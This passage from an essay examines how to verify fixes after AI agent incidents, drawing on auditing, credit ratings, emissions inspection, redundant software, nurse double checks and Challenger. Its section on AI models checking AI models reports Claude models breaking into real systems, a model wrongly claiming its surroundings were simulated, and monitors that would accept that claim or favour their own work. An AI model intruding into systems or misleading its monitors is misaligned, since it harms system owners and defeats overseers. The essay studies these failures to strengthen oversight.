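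Auditors may use some work by company staff, but they must obtain the principal evidence themselves. In one of the standard's examples, a company has failed to reconcile bank accounts at 50 subsidiaries. The auditor can test a few locations directly and rely partly on competent, objective company staff for the rest. If the company has only one account, the auditor will probably have to do most of the work.

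The auditor may give only two opinions, that the weakness still exists or that it no longer exists. A qualified opinion is not allowed. If the company restricts the auditor's work in any way, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. AI evaluators could usefully copy this rule, since a favourable report based on partial access is easily mistaken for one based on full access. The auditor's opinion covers only the named weakness on the named date, not the company's other controls.

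This arrangement has gaps. An auditor who finds that the weakness persists does not have to issue a report, but without one must tell the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) in writing. The auditor must also consider the finding when reviewing the company's quarterly disclosures, but investors may never see a separate report. The auditor is not strictly financially independent either, because the company pays the fee. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion rather than permission, and the company keeps trading throughout, whereas the AI company in the clinic case has to decide whether to switch a dangerous feature back on.

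Companies probably use the standard rarely, though nobody seems to publish a count. The engagement is voluntary, and a company can wait for its next annual audit, which examines its controls anyway. When the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the original version, Auditing Standard No. 4, *CFO* reported that companies and their auditors already had to report on control gaps each year. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Releases Internal Controls Standard*, board member Daniel Goelzer thought the proposal important, but called it a "narrowly drawn tool" and hoped it "will be used sparingly". The standard shows that a profession can write workable rules for checking a fix, but it offers little evidence that companies will volunteer for the check.

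### Hard cases

A safety team that reports to the head of research is independent for some incidents but not others. If the product team wrote a faulty prompt and the head of research has no authority over products, the safety team can review the repair with reasonable organisational independence. If the cause lies in training, as it may in the clinic case, the head of research is responsible for both the fault and the people judging the fix. Most organisation charts would show the safety team as a separate department, but the head of research could still overrule it, so it should report to someone else for that incident.

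A rival AI company is organisationally independent, competent and has its own tests. It is not financially independent, because it may gain customers if it finds the incident unresolved. It might also be lenient if it expects the competitor to review one of its own incidents later. A rival could still be a good verifier where others can reproduce its results, because if anyone can trigger the same deletion, the fault is real regardless of who found it. But it would be a mistake to let a rival keep a competitor's product off the market. The company under review also has good reason to withhold its training methods, so the rival may not get enough access.

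A former employee who still holds shares no longer has a boss at the company, but does have a financial stake in the verdict. The temptation grows with the size of the holding, but US audit rules bar auditors on an engagement from owning any shares in the client, however few. Selling the shares would remove this conflict. That may be impossible if the company is private and controls who can sell, which also gives it leverage over the reviewer. A former employee who helped design the agent's training lacks technical independence even after selling everything.

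A useful test of an evaluator's financial independence is what they would lose by refusing to approve the fix. Even an unpaid evaluator may depend on the company if it gives them free computing credits. Credits that cover only the tests for this incident, and that the company cannot withdraw, are best treated as a form of access. They are closer to a salary if they also support the evaluator's other research and the company decides each year whether to renew them.

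## How a stake in the outcome changes the judgement of a fix

In the clinic case, the head of the product team has a strong reason to approve the fix. Refusing would mean that the deletion commands stay off, customers complain, and the engineers spend another month on an old fault instead of a new feature. If the team closes the incident and the fix then fails, most of the lost records will belong to other people.

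The main argument for separating fixer and approver is that the fixer has a stake in the outcome. People who made a fix gain from closing the incident early, while others bear much of the harm if the fix doesn't work. A stake in a decision shifts people's judgement, even when they are honest, so a fixer who can also approve the fix will tend to close the incident too soon.

### A rule for when to close

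Suppose the approver can either close the incident now or order another round of work that would find and repair any remaining fault. Let *p* be the chance that the fix has failed, *L* the loss a failed fix would cause, and *D* the loss from the delay. The expected loss is *pL* from closing now and *D* from waiting, so the approver should close when *p* is below *D*/*L*. If *L* is 100 times *D*, the threshold is 1%.

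Suppose the approver bears the whole cost of the delay but only a share *s* of the loss. A self-interested approver compares *psL* with *D* and closes the incident when *p* is below *D*/(*sL*). With *D* = 1, *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.1, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. This can happen even if the approver estimates *p* accurately and reports it honestly.

An approver with the higher threshold wants much less testing. Suppose that one fix in five fails, which is within the usual range for ordinary software, and that a failed fix causes a visible failure in 1% of test runs. The chance that the fix has failed drops below 10% after 81 clean runs, and below 1% after 320. The self-interested approver therefore stops after about a quarter of the testing that the risk warrants.

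An approver who bears a tenth of the loss and a tenth of the burden of delay would use the correct threshold of 1%, because the two shares cancel out. Unequal shares distort the threshold, and can make it too low as well as too high. Suppose newspapers would blame an official for the next deleted database, but not for the thousands of hours that customers spend clearing out databases by hand. This official bears none of the burden of delay, so the threshold is zero. Testing can't bring *p* down to zero, so the official never has a reason to approve anything.

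A reviewer with no stake in the outcome has no selfish reason to approve or reject a fix, and may simply do whatever is least work. An independent reviewer therefore still needs an incentive to judge the fix carefully.

### Whether honest people misjudge

The formula describes someone who estimates *p* correctly and then weighs it selfishly. If a stake also distorts the estimate, the two errors compound. If a product team has a 10% threshold but unknowingly halves its estimate of *p*, it will close the incident whenever the true chance of failure is below 20%.

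Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this distortion in 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. They gave the auditors five problems on which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. On the other hand, the auditors only imagined the role, and they had reason to be careful because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

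A second experiment tested whether people can correct the bias when they want to. The researchers put 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. After advising their own side, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

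The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win future business from the client. The side an agent was on made a large difference to their private valuation, but the pay scheme made no significant difference. With only 56 agents spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. But the agents on a flat fee had nothing to gain from favouring their side, and valuations were again biased in a third experiment, where every agent received a flat fee.

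This suggests that cancelling the product team's bonuses would not make the team neutral. An engineer who has spent six weeks telling colleagues that the new prompt works is in much the same position as these agents. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, asking the team to be objective or to declare its interests will not help much.

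### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

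Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a scheme with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
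- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while re-checks of the same plants found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

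The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, the ones the regulator punished severely. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where someone was likely to act on them.

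The Gujarat experiment introduced four reforms together, so it cannot show how much each contributed or whether changing who pays auditors would be enough. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the reforms would work alone. Paying auditors from a central fund, for example, would still let plants shop around for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

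Many of the Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented their readings, which is a cruder problem than the unconscious bias of the agents who valued the company. The same reforms might do less to reduce unconscious bias. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues mention that the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

Still, the accuracy bonus is a good way to deal with reviewers who have no reason to approve, because it rewarded auditors for agreeing with an independent measurement rather than for finding violations. An AI company could do something similar by having a second laboratory repeat a random fifth of the tests on a repaired agent. This would work for checking how often the agent still deletes the wrong database, but not for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because there is no correct measurement to compare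 that decision with.

### Verifiers paid by the people they check

Investors used to pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P was stricter than Moody's until it began charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

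Higher ratings can still be accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. Perhaps issuers gave more information to agencies they were paying. An AI company might also be more open with an evaluator it has hired, which would be an advantage of letting the company pay.

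Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, offer stronger evidence that agencies favour their clients. They studied loans on which the interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls. A downgrade would typically cost the borrower about $520,000 a year, but the amount varies, even over the life of one loan. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter, and slower when they did. The effect was stronger for more profitable clients. Among borrowers with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default, so better information does not explain the agencies' reluctance to downgrade them.

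The same study found that the banks that made these loans charged more when the agency had a stronger conflict of interest, so they apparently knew about it. The banks were also more likely to sell such loans. The investors who bought them, who tend to be less well informed, did not demand the same compensation, so they bore the cost. The clinics are more like these investors than the banks, because they cannot read the agent's logs.

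Changing who pays can move the stake elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors lean towards what those investors want. Ownership can matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments.

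Vehicle inspections are closer to checking a repaired AI system, because the inspector has to say whether a machine passes a test. In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study what happened when a new company entered an area. The pass rate on the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, which roughly halved the rejection rate. The increase began at least six months before the new company opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes. Local air pollution rose by about 20%.

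Drivers in Chile paid for their inspections both before and after the new inspection company arrived, but afterwards they could also go elsewhere. For AI incidents, this suggests that an AI company's freedom to choose its evaluator may do more harm than the fee it pays. An evaluator who hopes for the company's next contract is in the same position as a Chilean station with a competitor nearby.

Competition had a much smaller effect in New York. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests and found that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by only 0.07 percentage points, or about one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. Barahona and colleagues think the effect was small because most of the damage comes with the first competitor, and New York's stations already had many competitors. The stations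 still had a motive to be lenient, since failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year.

### Where the argument is weaker

One objection is that reputation and legal liability already give the fixer enough reason to be careful. A company that closes incidents too early can lose customers and face lawsuits, which increases its share of the loss. If that share, *s*, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 10% to 2%.

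The two largest credit rating agencies reached big settlements with the US government for inflating ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to accurate ratings. But Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to downgrade paying clients afterwards. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so if a disaster is large enough, the company will pay for only a small share of the harm, whatever the law says. Nor can penalties easily correct a bias that people don't know they have.

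Reputation and liability should work best as incentives when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. A deleted customer database meets all three conditions, so the AI company has a fairly strong reason to fix that fault properly. Reputation gives the company much less reason to fix the fault behind the stolen password in the simulation, because that harm meets none of the conditions.

Another objection is that people who have to live with a failure may be stricter than any outsider, and the New York data give this some support. Some organisations, such as police departments, universities and electricity companies, run stations that test only their own vehicles. After allowing for make, age, mileage and location, these stations had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than stations open to the public, and they did not become more lenient when they had more competitors nearby.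 However, Bennett and colleagues used these stations to study competition, not to show that owners are strict, and the lower pass rate could have other causes. For example, police cars may get heavier use than family cars.

The Chilean study supports the same conclusion. Stations facing a new competitor also passed more cars on the safety check, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers learned about the faults anyway and either repaired them or drove more carefully. Drivers have more reason to deal with bad brakes, which endanger them directly, than with exhaust, which harms everyone in the city.

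This objection is therefore a good one when the harm stays with the people who approve the fix. If the AI company's engineers use the coding agent on their own databases and lose their own work, they can probably be trusted to decide when the agent is safe to use again. The objection is weaker when the company bears the loss but the team that signs off does not, and weaker still when the loss falls on someone outside the company, such as a veterinary clinic.

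A stake in the outcome can also affect physical measurements, such as pollution readings and car emissions tests. These are a fairer comparison for engineers than the work of accountants and rating agencies, which involves a lot of opinion, or the accounting problems in the auditors' experiment, which were deliberately ambiguous. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for real repairs to explain.

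The effect of competition seems to depend on how easily the inspector can cheat. The New York test reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored faults, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so newer cars were harder to cheat on. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars but had little effect on the rate for the newer ones.

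Testing a repaired AI model leaves plenty of room for judgement, because someone has to choose the scenarios, the number of runs and what counts as a failure. None of these studies examined engineers approving their own repairs, so they give no estimate of how prematurely a product team would close an incident. They do suggest that someone outside the team should choose the test and set the pass mark in advance. The product team could then run the final test itself without much harm.

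## When a second reviewer misses the same faults

An engineer with nothing to gain from closing the clinic incident could still approve a bad fix. Suppose the engineer who rebuilt the confirmation prompt assumed that a person always types the deletion command. The new prompt and the engineer's tests would then cover only typed commands, because someone who didn't think of scripts while writing the fix is unlikely to think of them while testing it. Those tests would all pass, and a held-out test would catch the fault only if its author had a different idea of how customers use the agent.

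This is the second main argument for separating fixer and approver, and it applies even when everyone is honest and nobody has a stake in the result. Its weakness is *shared error*, a fault that two reviewers miss for the same reason. A colleague who learned the system from the same documents and reads the engineer's summary before starting may also assume that a person types the command.

### How much a second reviewer adds

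Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad fix with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about whether the other will miss the same fix. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a bad fix is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared error. The table uses *m* = 0.2 and assumes that one fix in five is bad, that good fixes always pass, and that every reviewer has to approve.

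| Reviewers | Bad fixes that get through | Approved fixes that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 4.8% |
| Two, *r* = 0 | 4% | 1.0% |
| Two, *r* = 0.5 | 12% | 2.9% |
| Two, *r* = 1 | 20% | 4.8% |

Once the first reviewer has missed a bad fix, the second misses it with probability *m* + *r*(1 − *m*), which is 60% when *m* is 20% and *r* is 0.5. So a second reviewer who catches four in five bad fixes overall would catch only two in five of those the first missed.

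Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 80% of bad fixes have an obvious fault, which each reviewer misses 5% of the time, and 20% have a subtle one, which each misses 80% of the time. Each reviewer misses 20% of bad fixes overall, and both miss the same 13%, a correlation of about 0.56, only because subtle faults are hard for everyone to spot.

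### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already ran two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, and compared their outputs. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

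Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a trusted version.

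Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of those too. Comparing these two programs would have caught the Virginia program's errors only where their wrong answers differed.

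About half the faults affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once the computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the faults that remain when a fix reaches the approver are the ones a second person is most likely to miss.

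The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other software. Advocates of the method also criticised the experiment, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result shows that separate work is not enough to make errors independent, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless, since many pairs of programs never failed together.

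### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality. Two of these compared error rates, and only one of the two found a significant benefit.

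The other was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among nurses working with a double check, 67% missed the wrong dose and none missed the wrong drug. Among those checking alone, 91% missed the wrong dose and 46% missed the wrong drug. However, the study had only 43 pairs of nurses, and the two groups handled different drugs, so the nurses may have been more careful with the one that required a double check.

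Koyama and colleagues describe several ways a second check can fail. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. The first nurse may also "prime" the second by announcing the dose, so the second confirms a number instead of working it out. In the simulation, nurses found both planted errors more often when they checked independently than when a colleague had primed them.

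Two reviewers can catch fewer bad fixes than one if each relies on the other. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 20% of bad fixes, but each reviewer in a pair misses 40%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 22% of bad fixes will get past both of them, compared with 20% for the single reviewer.

Independent checks also seem to be rare in practice. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they watched. Nurses did an independent check for 1.0% of these doses and a primed check for 92.5%. The double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, though each took an average of 6.4 minutes. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely. They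 may have paid more attention to checks they chose to do, or the doses and moments they chose may have differed in other ways.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. Its reply seems fair, because most of the evidence concerns checks that were not independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, recommend that hospitals define an independent check, require it mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide enough staff for it. They also warn that studies often count a documented second check as compliance, whatever its quality. An AI company could make the same mistake by accepting a second signature on its closure form without assessing the quality of the check.

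### AI models that check AI models

AI companies often have AI models do the checking, because the records are too long for people to read. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, which led it to three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the set in August 2026 while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident.

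Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the breadth of the search, but four known cases are a weak test of the reviewer, because a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. If Claude has trouble recognising some kind of recklessness in its own transcripts, running it on more transcripts won't help.

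Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the original incidents. Some would have caught the one involving Claude Mythos 5, but others would have missed it because they would have accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that adopts the reasoning of the model it watches may repeat its mistakes.

Outside investigators face the same problem of scale. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people examined an incident at OpenAI that involved about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI gave them free credits and unusually high usage limits to speed up the analysis, which suggests that OpenAI's models did at least some of the reading.

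### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

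Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so these nine were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

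Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the overlap was also large on a second task with definite answers. Human judges seem to overlap less. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar difference in forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

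None of these experiments involved reviewing a repaired agent, so it would be wrong to put 0.39 or 0.77 into the formula and treat the result as a forecast. The experiments still make it unsafe to assume that *r* is close to zero.

### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also be lenient towards its own output, which would be closer to a conflict of interest than a shared blind spot. The evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that most judges rated text from their own model or a related one more favourably than human raters did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety test, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

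*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own work, nine were biased against it, and three showed almost no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text, but its data could not rule out the family effects of three to 12 percentage points that other studies report. Some apparent favouritism may come from judges being unsure which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed about 90% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

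How favorably a model judges its own work may depend more on context than on authorship. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier step in a conversation than when they saw it in a new one. Simply telling a model it had written something made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so a company that tests its monitor on other models' work may overestimate how well the monitor will check its own work.

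A company therefore can't assume that a model will be lenient towards itself, or that it won't. Shared errors seem a stronger reason than favouritism not to rely on a model to check its own work, because they would remain even if the model were perfectly impartial.

### Making reviewers' mistakes less alike

The simplest remedy is for the second reviewer to write new tests before seeing the fixer's. In the clinic case, a reviewer will probably type commands if they start from the product team's test plan, but may well try a script if they start from the customers' complaints.

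The reviewer should also begin with raw data. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. Because the copies were the same model, some of the original's error must have come from the context and not only from training. This is encouraging, because withholding the fixer's account is much easier than finding a reviewer with entirely different training.

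Using a different model family probably helps, but not much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to measure how often two of them accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With one method of reading that activity, this cut shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another, shared mistakes were slightly more common across families. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. A company choosing a second model should therefore consider how well it detects faults before considering who made it.

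Telling each reviewer to look for a particular failure may help. None of these studies tests that instruction directly, but Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers work out how several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their backups differ. For the clinic agent, one reviewer could try to get a bulk deletion past the new prompt while another looks for live databases that the agent mistakes for test copies.

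The company also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. So when a reviewer objects to a fix, someone should investigate the objection rather than let the other reviewers outvote it, even though this will delay some good fixes. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good fixes, at least one of them will object to 19% of good fixes.

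A company can measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap by giving them fixes it knows are bad. If each reviewer misses 20 out of 100 planted faults, about four should get past both reviewers if their errors are independent, and 12 if the correlation is 0.5. If the company doesn't know the right answers, it can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. Whenever two models both accepted both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But this method can't detect a shared error when both models are consistently wrong.

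### The cost of an outside view

People who are less likely to share the fixer's mistakes usually know less about the system. METR's investigators thought for some time that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. An engineer who had worked with those agents might have known this from the start. Similarly, an outsider reviewing the clinic agent might spend a week on a harmless warning and overlook an unusual database setting.

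Whether an outsider is a better second reviewer than a colleague depends on how much knowledge the outsider lacks. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of bad fixes. If a colleague has the same miss rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, the two together miss 12%. An outsider whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's could miss 60% and do equally well. But with an outsider who misses 50% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first reviewer's, the pair misses 14%, so the colleague would be the better choice.

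The outsider can reduce this drawback by first examining the raw logs, writing tests and recording a provisional verdict, and only then asking the product team to explain the system and point out mistakes. The team might still persuade the outsider to overlook a real fault, but anyone comparing the provisional and final verdicts could see what had changed and ask why.

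## Accidents after an organisation accepted its own fix

The evidence so far on biased and overlapping judgement comes from auditors, students, nurses and car inspectors, not from engineers deciding whether their own repair had made a dangerous machine safe. Official inquiries have reconstructed four such decisions because they ended in disaster or came close. Two concerned space shuttles, one a nuclear reactor and one an airliner. In each case, people knew about the fault, had acted on it, and judged it safe to carry on.

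### Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. Neither had expected gas to touch the rings, but it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, both organisations responded to further damage by raising the amount they would accept.

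A worse sign came from a flight in April 1985. When engineers took apart the joint at one booster's nozzle, they found that the first ring had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint". Under Marshall's rules, this barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or gave good reasons why it would not recur. But Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he waived it for each of the next six flights.

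Mulloy relied partly on a fix to the leak test. Before each launch, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure, the putty shielding the rings could hold the gas back and hide a leak, so Marshall raised the test pressure at the nozzle joint to 200 pounds per square inch. This made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings in flight. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. The type of putty and other things also changed over those years, so pressure may not explain the whole increase. But Thiokol and Marshall both knew that the test made holes in the putty and that these holes led to eroded rings.

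In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close old items in the problem-tracking system. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, recalled hearing that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems open for six months or more. On 6 December Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, some of which were plans for future tests. When the commission's chairman later asked him why he would close a problem he was still working out how to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 10 December Thiokol's project director sent the request to Marshall, noting that a full solution was still some time away. Marshall's staff recorded on 23 January 1986 that the problem "is considered closed".

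Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January, killing all seven people on board. It was a cold morning, and a joint in the right-hand booster had failed.

Mulloy testified that the closure was a mistake by the people who ran the tracking system, and that he had rejected Thiokol's request because the problem was not resolved. Quality staff normally alerted the pre-launch review to open problems, but they did not report this one because their system listed it as closed.

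The closure probably did not cause Challenger's launch, though. Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times, and it applied to the nozzle joint, whereas the joint that failed was a "field joint" between two sections of the rocket. Marshall's records for the field joints, which the Presidential Commission examined at a hearing in May 1986, show a closure on the same day but no launch constraint at any time. The episode is still evidence of how easily an unsolved problem could drop off the list.

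More senior NASA managers could have stopped the flights, but Marshall had not told them about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. The safety staff were badly placed to object because Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Russell recalled that this director wanted old problems closed, and the quality organisation kept the list. The director had also written in September that the seals needed priority attention, so he may not have thought the problem minor. Nobody invited a safety representative to the call on the night before launch, when Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold and their managers overruled them.

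The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA had placed safety offices under the organisations they were supposed to check, and that an effective safety programme could have prevented the Challenger accident. It also blamed staff cuts, unclear reporting rules and a failure to look for trends, even though field joints were damaged on more than half the missions from the tenth onwards. A larger safety staff might have spotted that trend even without more independence.

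### Vaughan's explanation

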